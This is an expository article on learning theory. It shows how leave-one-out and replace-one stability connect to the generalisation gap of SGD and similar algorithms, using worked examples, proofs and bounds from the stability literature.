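# Leave-one-out stability and generalisation in stochastic gradient descent: bounds, estimates and first-order approximations

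## Training error, test error and what leaving one example out can show

In machine learning, a model generalises when it performs about as well on new data as on its training data. Good performance in training does not guarantee this. A program that stored every training photograph with its label, and guessed at random for any other photograph, would score perfectly in training but do no better than chance on new photographs. Researchers have proposed many explanations of when the two kinds of performance stay close. One family of explanations is based on comparing the trained model with the model that the same training would have produced if a single example had been missing from the data.

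### Two kinds of risk

A training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ) consists of n examples. In CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs, each example z is a photograph paired with the name of one of ten classes, such as cat or truck. The theory assumes that every example, in training and afterwards, is drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. It fails when a model trained on daytime photographs has to label night-time ones.

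A model is a list w of numbers, its parameters, and training consists in choosing them. A loss function ℓ(w; z) measures how badly the model with parameters w does on the example z. There are two averages of this loss to keep apart:

- The population risk, R(w) = E ℓ(w; z), is the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution.
- The training risk, R_S(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; zᵢ), is the average loss on the n training examples.

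The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the training risk, R(w) − R_S(w). Some papers, including *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015), subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign. Practitioners cannot compute R(w) directly because the distribution is unknown, so they estimate it using the error on a test set of examples kept out of training.

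If we fixed w before seeing any data, the gap would be zero on average, because the training risk would be an ordinary sample average with expected value R(w). But training chooses w using the same examples that are used to compute the training risk, so the average gap can be nonzero. Any theory of the gap therefore has to account for how w depends on those examples.

### Stochastic gradient descent

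Most neural networks get their parameters from some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient ∇ℓ(w; z) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. SGD starts from some initial w₀. At each step it draws a training example z at random and moves the parameters a short way against that example's gradient:

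wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇ℓ(wₜ; z).

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. In practice each step usually averages the gradients of several examples, called a batch. When the batch is the whole training set, the method is full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which takes n steps if each step uses one example. Hardt and colleagues distinguish two common ways of drawing the examples. Sampling with replacement picks an example uniformly at random at every step, so one example may come up twice before another comes up at all. The other method shuffles the training set and cycles through it in the shuffled order.

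Even where the average gradient over the training set is zero, the gradients of individual examples generally are not. SGD with a fixed step size η therefore tends to keep fluctuating around a minimum of the training risk, by an amount that depends on η and on how much the gradients differ between examples.

A second object, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the loss. It records how the slopes themselves change as the parameters move, in other words the curvature. Gradients and Hessians are the raw material of every approximation to leaving an example out, and the proofs about SGD rely on four conditions that limit how a loss f may behave as a function of the parameters:

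- A function is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangents, f(u) ≥ f(v) + ∇f(v)·(u − v), like a bowl that may have a flat bottom.
- It is γ-strongly convex if the graph rises above each tangent by at least (γ/2)‖u − v‖², which rules out the flat bottom and makes the bowl at least as steep-sided as a fixed parabola.
- It is L-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between them: a hillside whose slope nowhere exceeds L.
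- It is β-smooth if its gradients at two points never differ by more than β times the distance between them, as on rolling ground without creases or sharp edges.

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so results that require convexity do not apply directly to such networks, though they may still be suggestive.

### From model classes to training algorithms

The older way to bound the gap considers what the model class can express and ignores the training algorithm. If the class is small enough relative to n, then with high probability the training risk is close to the population risk for all its members at once, including the one that training returns. For two-class problems, the usual measure of the class's size, or capacity, is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. *Applying statistical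 learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) gives an error term of order √(capacity/n), with a capacity that is roughly the number of parameters. This estimate is uninformative for real networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports an image network with 1,649,402 parameters trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The estimate is then about 5.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The network fitted every training image and still labelled 85.75 per cent of the test images correctly without data augmentation or weight decay, the two explicit safeguards against overfitting that the experiment varied. Assuming that SGD reaches only a small part of the class does not help, since the same networks can also fit random labels.

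An alternative to capacity bounds came from a much simpler method, the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new point by a vote among the k closest training points. Its VC dimension is infinite, so capacity bounds give no guarantee for it, but deleting one training point changes its predictions only near that point. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, credit Rogers and Wagner with using this insensitivity to derive an error guarantee in 1978, and say that what was new was the focus on "how the algorithm searches the space" rather than on the size of the space. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, constructed problems that a suitable algorithm can learn even though training risk does not converge to population risk uniformly across the class. In their general setting, a problem is learnable exactly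 when some stable algorithm comes close to minimising training risk as n grows. Hardt and colleagues then applied stability to SGD and obtained bounds that depend on the number and size of the steps, with no term for the number of parameters.

Stability means that changing one training example changes the trained model's losses only slightly. There are two standard ways to measure this. A delete-one comparison is between a model trained on all n examples and a model trained on the n − 1 left after removing one. In a replace-one comparison, a fresh draw takes the removed example's place, so both training sets have n examples. In either case, one can measure the change in loss on an unrelated test point or on the removed example. The change on the removed example bears most directly on generalisation. If a model does well on a photograph only when that photograph was in the training set, its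 success there is no evidence that it will do well on new photographs. When the comparison is stated carefully, the average size of this effect equals the expected generalisation gap. To compute the leave-one-out error, one takes the model trained without each example in turn, records its loss on that example, and averages the n losses. This average estimates population risk without a test set.

### A coin-tossing example

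A problem small enough to solve exactly will help to check the arguments. Each example z records one toss of a fair coin, +1 for heads and −1 for tails, so its mean is 0 and its variance σ² is 1. The model is a single number w, a guess at the mean, with loss ½(w − z)². The training set has n = 100 tosses, and training starts at w = 0 with step size η = 0.1.

The gradient of the loss is w − z and its Hessian is 1 everywhere, so the loss is strongly convex with γ = 1 and smooth with β = 1. It is not Lipschitz on the whole line, because a parabola gets steeper without limit. But an SGD step replaces w by (1 − η)w + ηz, a weighted average of the old guess and a toss. So w stays between −1 and 1, where the slope never exceeds L = 2.

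Write z̄ for the average of the 100 tosses. Since z² is always 1, expanding the square gives

R(w) = ½w² + ½ and R_S(w) = ½w² − w z̄ + ½,

and the generalisation gap is simply w z̄. It is positive whenever the guess has moved from zero towards the side on which the sample happens to have a surplus.

Take full-batch gradient descent first. The gradient of the training risk is w − z̄, so each step sets wₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)wₜ + η z̄. The distance from wₜ to z̄ shrinks by the factor 1 − η every time, and from a start at zero this gives

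wₜ = (1 − (1 − η)ᵗ) z̄.

After T steps the gap is therefore (1 − (1 − η)^T) z̄². The average of n independent tosses has variance σ²/n, which here is the expected value of z̄², and so

expected gap after T steps = (1 − (1 − η)^T) σ²/n.

For T = 1, 10 and 100 the values are 0.001, 0.0065 and 0.0100. The factor in front is the fraction of the distance to the sample mean that training has covered, which is 10 per cent after one step, about 65 per cent after ten and almost 100 per cent after a hundred. The factor σ²/n is the mean squared error of the sample mean as an estimate of the true mean.

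SGD that samples with replacement has the same expected gap as full-batch gradient descent. Given the training set, a randomly drawn toss has expected value z̄, so the expected value of w over the random draws follows the full-batch recursion. The gap w z̄ is linear in w, so its expected value depends only on z̄ and the expected value of w. Shuffling also gives the same expected gap, because each place in a shuffled order is equally likely to hold any of the 100 tosses. In other problems, where the gap is not linear in the parameters, the noise of SGD can increase or reduce it.

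The two methods do differ in how good a model they deliver, as the expected risks show.

| Steps T | Full-batch: training risk | Full-batch: population risk | SGD: training risk | SGD: population risk | Gap, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4991 | 0.5001 | 0.5040 | 0.5050 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.4956 | 0.5021 | 0.5185 | 0.5250 | 0.0065 |
| 100 | 0.4950 | 0.5050 | 0.5211 | 0.5311 | 0.0100 |

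The noise in SGD adds the same amount to both risks, about 0.026 by the hundredth step, so it doesn't change the gap between them. A small gap therefore doesn't imply a good model. The untrained guess w = 0 has no gap, and in this problem it is also the best possible guess. Training can fit only chance variation in the sample, so the population risk only rises. With a biased coin there would be something to learn and the risks would be different, but the formula for the expected gap would still hold, with σ² equal to the biased coin's variance.

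Suppose the sample has 55 heads and 45 tails, a surplus of typical size, and full-batch training runs until w = z̄ = 0.1. Leaving out one head would change w to 9/99, or about 0.0909, and raise the loss on that head from 0.4050 to 0.4132. Leaving out one tail would change w to about 0.1111 and raise the loss on that tail from 0.6050 to 0.6173. In both cases, including the toss in training slightly lowers the loss on it. Averaged over all 100 tosses, the leave-one-out error is 0.5051, compared with a training risk of 0.4950 and a population risk of 0.5050 at w = 0.1.

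The match is not always so close. With exactly 50 heads, the leave-one-out error is 0.5102 and the population risk is 0.5000; with 60 heads, they are 0.4897 and 0.5200. The estimate falls as the sample gets more lopsided, while the true risk rises. The leave-one-out error is right only on average over samples, where it equals 0.5051, the expected population risk of a model trained on 99 tosses. Most exact statements about leaving one out likewise hold in expectation over datasets and need extra support to apply to a single dataset.

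### The cost of retraining

For the coin, the mean of 99 tosses follows from the mean of 100 by arithmetic. For a neural network, the direct method is to retrain n times, leaving out a different example each time. This gives an exact answer but takes too much computation for all but small models. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) estimates that for ResNet-152, an image network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, it would mean fitting about 6 × 10⁷ parameters about 10⁷ times. K-fold cross-validation needs less computation because it splits the data into K blocks and trains K models, each without one block. But removing a block of thousands of examples does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

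Randomness in training increases the computation needed to measure the effect of one example. Two runs of SGD on identical data produce different models if they start from different parameters or visit the examples in a different order, and that difference can easily hide the effect of leaving one example out. To measure the effects of 50 examples, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs of GPT2-small, a small language model. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one copy on the full data and 50 more that each omitted one of the examples, all with the same starting parameters, shuffles and batch partitions. Studies that drop many examples at a time have trained far more models, using small networks. According to *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025), Ilyas and colleagues trained three million networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 to work out how much each training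 image mattered to the predictions.

Bounds and approximations are two alternatives to retraining. A bound limits how much removing or replacing an example can change the loss, and is proved from properties such as smoothness and from the number and size of the training steps. It is easy to evaluate once the constants are known, but may be far above the true effect. An approximation estimates the effect itself by treating the removal as a small change and keeping only the leading terms of a Taylor expansion. *Bergson* (2026) describes the two main versions, both available in the open-source library of the same name, which traces a model's behaviour to its training data. Unrolling differentiates the outcome back through every training step with respect to the weight of each example. Influence functions use a single saved copy of the model and the inverse of a Hessian to estimate where training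 would have ended without the example.

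## Why the generalisation gap equals each example's average effect on its own loss

In the coin example, having a toss in the training set slightly lowered the loss on that toss, and the average reduction was close to the generalisation gap. An example's self-influence is the amount by which its presence in the training set lowers the model's loss on that same example. For any loss and any training algorithm, the expected gap equals the average self-influence, provided the comparison replaces the example rather than deleting it. The proof takes four lines and uses the fact that the training examples were selected purely by chance.

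### Exchanging a training example for a fresh one

Let A(S) be the parameters that the algorithm A returns from the training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ). Let z′ be another example drawn from the same distribution, independently of S, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′.

1. By the definition of training risk, E R_S(A(S)) = (1/n) Σ E ℓ(A(S); zᵢ).
2. Since z′ is independent of S, it is a fresh example for the model A(S), so E R(A(S)) = E ℓ(A(S); z′).
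3. Both zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from one distribution, so exchanging their names leaves every expected value as it was. The exchange turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾ and z′ into zᵢ, which gives E ℓ(A(S); z′) = E ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ).
4. Line 3 holds for every i. Averaging it over i and subtracting line 1 gives the exchange identity:

E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S); zᵢ)].

The left side is the expected gap. Each term on the right is the loss on zᵢ after training with z′ in its place, minus the loss on zᵢ after training with zᵢ itself.

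In the coin example, the formula gives the same gap as the direct calculation. After T steps of full-batch gradient descent the guess is w = c z̄, with c = 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ, so replacing zᵢ by z′ moves the guess by c(z′ − zᵢ)/n. If we subtract the loss on zᵢ before the replacement from the loss on zᵢ after it, the squared terms cancel in expectation. This leaves the expected value of −zᵢ · c(z′ − zᵢ)/n, which is cσ²/n.

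Lines 2 and 3 use independence, but the argument needs slightly less. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) assumes only exchangeability in its version of the leave-one-out result below, meaning that the joint distribution of the examples stays the same when they are swapped. Real datasets can violate even this. Suppose every training photograph appears twice in the dataset, while new photographs arrive singly. A training photograph then has a duplicate among the other examples and a new photograph does not, so swapping them would change the joint distribution. Replacing one copy of a training photograph barely changes the loss on it, because the other copy is still in the training set, so the average self-influence is far smaller than the generalisation gap.

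The equality doesn't require the algorithm to be symmetric, meaning that its output does not depend on the order of the examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff assume symmetry, which makes all n terms of the sum equal, so any single i can stand for the average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep the average and don't need the assumption. Without symmetry, the terms can be very unequal. For example, if SGD makes one pass through 100 tosses in a fixed order with step size 0.1, the last toss has weight 0.1 in the final guess and the first has weight 0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹, about 0.000003. In this problem those weights are also the expected self-influences, and their average is 0.0100, the same gap as before. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, point out that shuffling the data first makes any algorithm symmetric. The expectation is then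 also taken over the shuffles, as it is over all of SGD's random choices in the proof by Hardt and colleagues.

### Deleting an example instead

Removing zᵢ without replacing it leaves n − 1 examples, S₋ᵢ. The model A(S₋ᵢ) was trained without zᵢ, so zᵢ is a fresh example for it, and E ℓ(A(S₋ᵢ); zᵢ) is the expected population risk after training on n − 1 examples. The leave-one-out error averages these losses over i, so it is an unbiased estimate of that risk. Litman and Guo's version allows held-out blocks of any size, so K-fold cross-validation is also unbiased, but for the risk of a model trained on n − n/K examples.

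The two results are easy to run together. Replacement concerns the gap at n, and deletion concerns the risk itself at n − 1. If rₙ and tₙ are the expected population and training risks after training on n examples, then

average self-influence under deletion = rₙ₋₁ − tₙ = (rₙ − tₙ) + (rₙ₋₁ − rₙ).

The first bracket is the generalisation gap. The second is how much adding one training example reduces the loss on an unrelated test point. For the fully trained coin at n = 100, the first is 0.01000 and the second is 0.00005, so the second hardly matters.

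For most algorithms, adding or removing one example changes the population risk very little, but the algebra does not guarantee this. A rule could train sensibly on an even number of examples and return an arbitrary model on an odd number. With 100 examples, every deletion leaves 99, so the leave-one-out error is an unbiased estimate of the arbitrary model's risk, not the risk of the model trained on all 100. Kearns and Ron base one of their counterexamples on a rule that treats even and odd sample sizes differently.

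### Right on average, wrong on the dataset at hand

Even when training on n − 1 examples instead of n makes little difference, an unbiased estimate can be far off on a particular dataset. The standard example comes from *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979), and Kearns and Ron give it in a simpler form. Every input is the same, its label is positive or negative with equal probability, and the rule predicts whichever label is more common in the training set. The true error is 50 per cent whichever label the rule predicts.

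Suppose the training set has 50 labels of each kind. If we delete a positive one, 49 positives remain against 50 negatives, so the rule predicts negative, which is wrong for the deleted example. The prediction is also wrong if we delete a negative one, so the leave-one-out error is 100 per cent. The training error is 50 per cent, which happens to equal the true error.

An even split has a probability of about 8 per cent at n = 100, and roughly 0.8/√n in general. In all other datasets, deleting one label does not change the majority, so the leave-one-out error is the minority's share, which averages 45.7 per cent. The average over both cases is 50 per cent, as it must be. The estimate is therefore usually a little too low and occasionally far too high. Its root-mean-square error is 15 percentage points, compared with 5 for a test set of 100 fresh examples.

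Any two of the n leave-one-out models share n − 2 training examples, so their tests are not independent. In the evenly split dataset, all n tests fail together. If the tests were independent, leave-one-out would be as accurate as the fresh test set. Kearns and Ron say that much optimism about the method comes from assuming this independence.

They also construct a learning rule for which the leave-one-out estimate is always wrong. The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to N − 1 arranged in a circle, with N even, and the correct label is always 0. Every model the rule can choose assigns the label 1 to one half of the circle, so its true error is 50 per cent. The rule uses the sum of the training inputs to choose the half. The deletion tests all fail on half of the possible datasets and all succeed on the other half, so the leave-one-out error is always either 100 per cent or 0. Its average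 equals the true error, but each estimate is off by 50 percentage points.

The exchange identity also holds only on average. For the fully trained coin with exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses, the gap is 0, but replacing a toss raises the loss on it by 0.0101 on average. With 60 heads, the gap is 0.04 and the average effect is 0.0097. Large positive and negative gaps on different datasets could also cancel and leave a small expected gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out for algorithms that nearly minimise the training risk. Such an algorithm's training risk cannot be much higher than that of the best fixed model, so large negative gaps are too rare to cancel much. If the expected gap is at most ε, the training risk is on average within e of its minimum, and no loss exceeds B in absolute value, then the expected absolute gap is at most ε + 2e + 2B/√n. For error rates, where B = 1, the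 last term is 0.02 at n = 10,000.

### Nearest neighbours and the first guarantees

If no two inputs coincide, the one-nearest-neighbour rule has zero training error whatever its true error, because each training point is its own nearest neighbour. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, give this as the reason training error had been discounted for such rules.

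For a nearest-neighbour classifier, leave-one-out error compares each point's label with that of its nearest other point. Suppose there are two classes, neighbouring points belong to the same class, and a random 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, in both the training set and fresh data. A fresh point's label then disagrees with its nearest neighbour's when exactly one of the two is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. The leave-one-out error also averages 18 per cent, so it matches the expected error on fresh data. In the exchange identity, including an example in training lowers the expected loss on it from 0.18 to 0, which accounts for the entire generalisation gap.

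At an unrelated test point the effect of deletion is tiny. Removing one of n training points alters the prediction there only if the removed point was the nearest, which has probability 1/n. So an algorithm can be very sensitive to an example at that example and hardly sensitive to it anywhere else. The accuracy of leave-one-out error depends on the second kind of sensitivity. Devroye and Wagner's paper on potential functions has an inequality that makes this exact for symmetric classification rules. If p is the probability that deleting one example changes the prediction at a fresh point, then

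E(leave-one-out error − true error)² ≤ 1/(2n) + 3p.

For k nearest neighbours, p is at most k/n, and the bound shrinks like 1/n. For the majority vote, deleting an example changes the prediction only if the dataset is evenly split and the deleted example has the label the rule was predicting. At n = 100, this makes p about 0.04 and the bound 0.124. The actual mean-square error is 0.022, so the bound is five or six times too large even in its hard case.

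In *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules* (1978), Rogers and Wagner had already proved a bound of the form A/n for every rule that classifies using the k closest training points. The constant A depends only on k and the number of classes, so the bound holds for any data distribution. As Devroye and Wagner quote it, the bound is (0.25 + 6k)/n + 4k/n². For one neighbour and 10,000 examples, the root-mean-square error is at most 2.5 percentage points.

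A mean-square bound gives relatively weak control over rare large errors. Devroye and Wagner therefore proved a second kind of bound, in which the probability of an error larger than a given tolerance falls exponentially with n. This bound is loosened by a constant that depends on how many points can share a nearest neighbour. The maximum is 2 on a line, 6 in the plane and possibly as high as 3ᵈ − 1 in d dimensions. In the plane, with one neighbour and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the exponential bound becomes tighter than the bound derived from the mean square only at about ten million examples.

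The guarantee is weaker for potential function rules, in which each training example votes for its own label with a weight that depends on its distance from the new point. Devroye and Wagner bound the mean-square error by A/√n, provided that the non-zero weights do not get arbitrarily small relative to the largest. A rule that counts all examples within a fixed radius equally satisfies this condition. When the radius covers all the data, the rule becomes a majority vote, and no faster rate is possible for it because the vote splits evenly with probability of order 1/√n. The theorem does not cover bell-shaped weights, which approach zero without reaching it, and Devroye and Wagner did not know whether it could be extended to them.

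### Rules that minimise training error

All of these guarantees rely on predictions that rarely change when one example goes. A rule that picks the model with the fewest training errors may not behave like that. If two very different models fit the data almost equally well, one example can tip the choice. Kearns and Ron asked for less: an assurance that leave-one-out error is not much worse than training error as a guide to true error. They called this a sanity check. For a rule that minimises training error over a class of VC dimension d, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, leave-one-out error differs from true error by at most

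(8/δ) √((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2)/n).

Apart from constants, logarithms and the factor 1/δ, this is the rate √(d/n) of the classical bound for training error, but the constants and the 1/δ make it much looser. With d = 10, a million examples and 90 per cent confidence, the formula gives 1.05, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1, while the classical bound gives 0.023. Kearns and Ron say they were interested in qualitative behaviour, and the result is best read that way. Some such dependence on δ is unavoidable in general, because the leave-one-out estimate for the majority vote is wrong by 50 points with a probability that falls only as 1/√n.

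One step of their proof applies directly to self-influence. It shows that, for an exact minimiser, deleting an example never lowers the loss on that example. Let h minimise the total loss on all n examples, and let hᵢ minimise it on the n − 1 examples other than zᵢ, over the same class. Then the total loss of h on all n examples is at most that of hᵢ, and the total loss of hᵢ on the n − 1 examples is at most that of h. Adding these inequalities and cancelling the losses on the n − 1 examples gives ℓ(h; zᵢ) ≤ ℓ(hᵢ; zᵢ). This holds for each example in each dataset, without averaging.

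For gradient descent, Kearns and Ron offer only an intuition. Each example contributes a term to the gradient that lowers its own loss, and deleting the example removes that term. They say this argument is valid only for a single step and leave the case of multiple steps as an open problem.

Other algorithms can have negative self-influence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a problem in which a model is a finite set of points between 0 and 1, with loss 1 on the points in the set and 0 on all others. Their learning rule returns the training sample itself, unless two of its points coincide. If the data have a continuous distribution, the training risk is 1 and the population risk is 0. Training on an example raises its loss from 0 to 1, so the gap is −1. This is the largest possible gap in magnitude, even though the population risk is the best possible.

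### The circularity objection

Because the expected gap and the average self-influence are the same number, it is circular to say that a model generalises because its average self-influence is small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove in their lemma that an algorithm is stable in this average sense at a given rate exactly when its expected gap is small at that rate. Measuring self-influence does not remove the circularity. Retraining without each example in turn gives an estimate of the population risk, which a test set would have given with less computation, and does not explain why the risk is what it is.

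The complaint is correct about the identity alone, but an identity can still be useful if one side is easier to work on than the other. A firm's profit is by definition its income minus its costs, which doesn't explain a good year but shows an analyst where to look. The exchange identity replaces a question about unseen data with a question about how far, and in which direction, one example moves the model during training. The algorithm's update rule can help to answer that.

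In the coin example, the step size, the number of steps, the sample size n and the variance of a toss fully determine a toss's expected effect on its own loss. The calculation doesn't assume that the gap is small, so it explains why the gap is small when n is large or training is short. The update rule is only part of the explanation, because the same rule produces twice the gap on data with twice the variance.

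Fan and Lei, in *High-Probability Generalization Bounds for Pointwise Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, distinguish two tasks: showing that stability leads to generalisation, and deriving a particular algorithm's stability from quantities such as its step size and number of iterations. The circularity objection applies only to an account that stops after the first. Hardt and colleagues carry out the second for SGD. When two training sets differ in one example, SGD picks that example with probability only 1/n at each step, and the step size and the slope of the loss limit how far apart that example can push the two runs. The argument uses no test data, but it bounds the worst-case effect over all datasets and test points rather than computing the average in the exchange identity, which may be far smaller.

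## Kinds of stability and the guarantees each one gives

A limit on how much one example can change the loss, combined with the exchange identity, gives a bound on the generalisation gap. The limit may hold in the worst case or only on average, and it may apply to the loss on the removed example or on an unrelated one. Depending on these choices, some kinds of stability bound the gap on nearly every dataset, others bound only its expected value, and one guarantees little about the gap unless the algorithm also minimises training risk.

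### Five definitions

Let Dᵢ(z) be the change in the loss at z when training leaves out zᵢ, and Cᵢ(z) the change when a fresh draw z′ takes the place of zᵢ:

Dᵢ(z) = ℓ(A(S₋ᵢ); z) − ℓ(A(S); z) and Cᵢ(z) = ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z) − ℓ(A(S); z).

The five kinds of stability, each at level ε, are these conditions on the algorithm A:

- Uniform stability: |Cᵢ(z)| ≤ ε for every dataset S, every i, every replacement z′ and every test point z.
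- Hypothesis stability: E|Dᵢ(z)| ≤ ε for every i, where z is a fresh example.
- Leave-one-out cross-validation stability, or CV stability for short: for every i, |Dᵢ(zᵢ)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε and δ both tend to 0 as n grows.
- On-average stability: |(1/n) Σ E Cᵢ(zᵢ)| ≤ ε.
- On-average model stability: (1/n) Σ E‖A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) − A(S)‖ ≤ ε, which measures the distance between parameters instead of a difference in losses. A variant averages the squared distance and requires it to be at most ε².

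Bousquet and Elisseeff define uniform stability with Dᵢ in place of Cᵢ. A replacement is a deletion followed by an addition, so uniform stability at level u for deletion implies a level of at most 2u for replacement. The converse can fail, for example when a rule treats even and odd sample sizes differently. They also use an averaged form of CV stability, E|Dᵢ(zᵢ)| ≤ ε, which they call pointwise hypothesis stability. If the loss is bounded, CV stability and its averaged form imply each other, though not at the same rate.

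SGD makes random choices, so Hardt and colleagues average the loss over those choices before taking the worst case over datasets and test points. High-probability theorems for deterministic algorithms then apply to this averaged loss, not to the loss of a single run.

### Which algorithms have which kind

Uniform stability in its deletion form implies the other three conditions on losses. The fully trained coin model is uniformly stable. With 100 tosses, replacing one changes the guess by at most 0.02 and the loss on any toss by just under 0.04. This maximum change in loss is about four times the average self-influence of 0.01, because it occurs only when the sample is almost entirely heads or almost entirely tails.

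A penalty on large parameters gives uniform stability much more widely. Suppose every loss is convex and L-Lipschitz, and training minimises F_S(w) = R_S(w) + λ‖w‖². Let w be the minimiser for S and w′ the minimiser for S⁽ⁱ⁾. The penalty makes both objectives strongly convex, so F_S is higher at w′ than at w by at least λ‖w′ − w‖², and the other objective is higher at w than at w′ by at least the same amount. When we add the two inequalities, everything cancels except the losses on zᵢ and z′, which contribute at most 2L‖w′ − w‖/n. Hence

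‖w′ − w‖ ≤ L/(λn), and no loss changes by more than L²/(λn).

This agrees with Bousquet and Elisseeff's result for penalised kernel methods, and it also proves on-average model stability at level L/(λn).

A deterministic classification algorithm judged by counting errors cannot have a useful level of uniform stability unless its predictions don't depend on the training data. If two datasets lead to different predictions, we can change one dataset into the other, one example at a time, and at some step a prediction must flip, which changes the loss at that point by 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem for support vector machines, which are penalised linear classifiers, by using a clipped loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the prediction moves from the decision boundary to a safe distance on the correct side.

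The k-nearest-neighbour rule has hypothesis stability at level k/n. For larger k, Bousquet and Elisseeff quote a lower level, (4/n)√(k/2π), which is about 8/n for 25 neighbours. But in the earlier example with noisy labels, the one-nearest-neighbour rule has neither CV stability nor on-average stability, because its average self-influence of 0.18 does not shrink as n grows.

A parity rule does the reverse. It predicts "positive" for every input if the training set has an even number of positive labels, and "negative" for every input otherwise. If labels are fair coin tosses, deleting one example flips every prediction with probability one half, so the rule has neither hypothesis stability nor CV stability. Yet it barely overfits, because its generalisation gap is the same size as the difference between the sample's share of positives and the population's, which averages at most 1/(2√n). The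 rule therefore has on-average stability.

Majority vote has CV stability, because near-ties become rare as n grows.

A small change to the parity rule produces CV stability without hypothesis stability. The modified rule labels an input x using the parity of the positives among training examples not located at x. Deleting zᵢ then never changes the prediction at zᵢ, so Dᵢ(zᵢ) is always 0. With fair labels, the true error is 50 per cent. But the rule labels every training example correctly if the total number of positives is odd, and every one incorrectly if the total is even. The gap between training error and true error therefore averages zero across datasets but is plus or minus 50 points on each one.

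Neither hypothesis stability nor CV stability implies the other. Together they imply on-average stability, because deleting zᵢ from S and then adding z′ gives S⁽ⁱ⁾. CV stability limits how much the deletion changes the loss at zᵢ, and hypothesis stability limits how much the addition changes it, since zᵢ is by then independent of the training set.

If the loss is L-Lipschitz, on-average model stability at level ε implies on-average stability at level Lε. Uniform stability does not imply on-average model stability. For example, a uniformly stable algorithm for training a network stays uniformly stable if it also swaps two hidden units, along with their connections, whenever the number of positive labels is odd, because the swap leaves every prediction unchanged. But the swap can move the parameters a long way. Parameter distance is still convenient for analysing SGD, because SGD's updates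 act directly on the parameters. Later results on SGD use it to relax the Lipschitz assumption.

### Guarantees from the averaged conditions

For hypothesis stability, Bousquet and Elisseeff extend Devroye and Wagner's inequality for leave-one-out error to any loss between 0 and B. If the level is h, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

population risk ≤ leave-one-out error + √((B² + 6Bnh)/(2nδ)).

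For one nearest neighbour, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.084. This term grows with k, although voting among more neighbours seems more robust to noise. Bousquet and Elisseeff note this oddity and point to exponential bounds for the same rule that do not depend on k.

Their companion bound for training risk replaces 6Bnh with 12Bnc, where c is the level of pointwise hypothesis stability. The theorem is false in that form. The parity rule that ignores x has c = 0, so its gap would be at most 0.032 with 95 per cent probability at n = 10,000, but the gap is 0.5 on half of all datasets. One step of the proof wrongly uses c to bound a change in loss at a point outside both training sets, which is the change that h measures. If that step uses h instead, the rest of the proof gives 6Bn(h + c), so a guarantee for training risk needs both kinds of stability.

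CV stability is enough by itself for an algorithm that exactly minimises training risk. Deleting an example then never lowers the loss on it, so the average size of Dᵢ(zᵢ) equals rₙ₋₁ − tₙ, the expected population risk at n − 1 minus the expected training risk at n. The expected training risk tₙ cannot exceed r*, the lowest population risk in the class, because the minimiser fits the sample at least as well as the best fixed model does. It follows that

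rₙ₋₁ − r* ≤ rₙ₋₁ − tₙ,

and if CV stability sends the right side to zero, the algorithm converges to the best model in the class. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002) proved that, for minimisers of training risk, a condition of this kind is necessary as well as sufficient for such convergence. For other symmetric algorithms they also require that deleting an example barely changes the population risk or the training risk. The parity rule that ignores x fails this requirement, because deleting one positive example can switch its training error from 0 to 100 per cent.

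### From the expected gap to nearly every dataset

Uniform stability at level ε limits the expected gap to ε. Bousquet and Elisseeff extended this to a guarantee for nearly every dataset with McDiarmid's inequality. If changing one example never moves a quantity by more than c, the inequality says that the quantity exceeds its mean by more than c√(n ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. Replacing one example moves the population risk by at most ε and the training risk by at most ε + B/n. With c = 2ε + B/n, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

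gap ≤ ε + (2nε + B)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 10,000, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.037 if ε = 1/n = 0.0001 and 2.47 if ε = 1/√n = 0.01. The second value is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1. More data does not help when ε = 1/√n, because the main term is √(2 ln(1/δ)), or 2.45, at every sample size.

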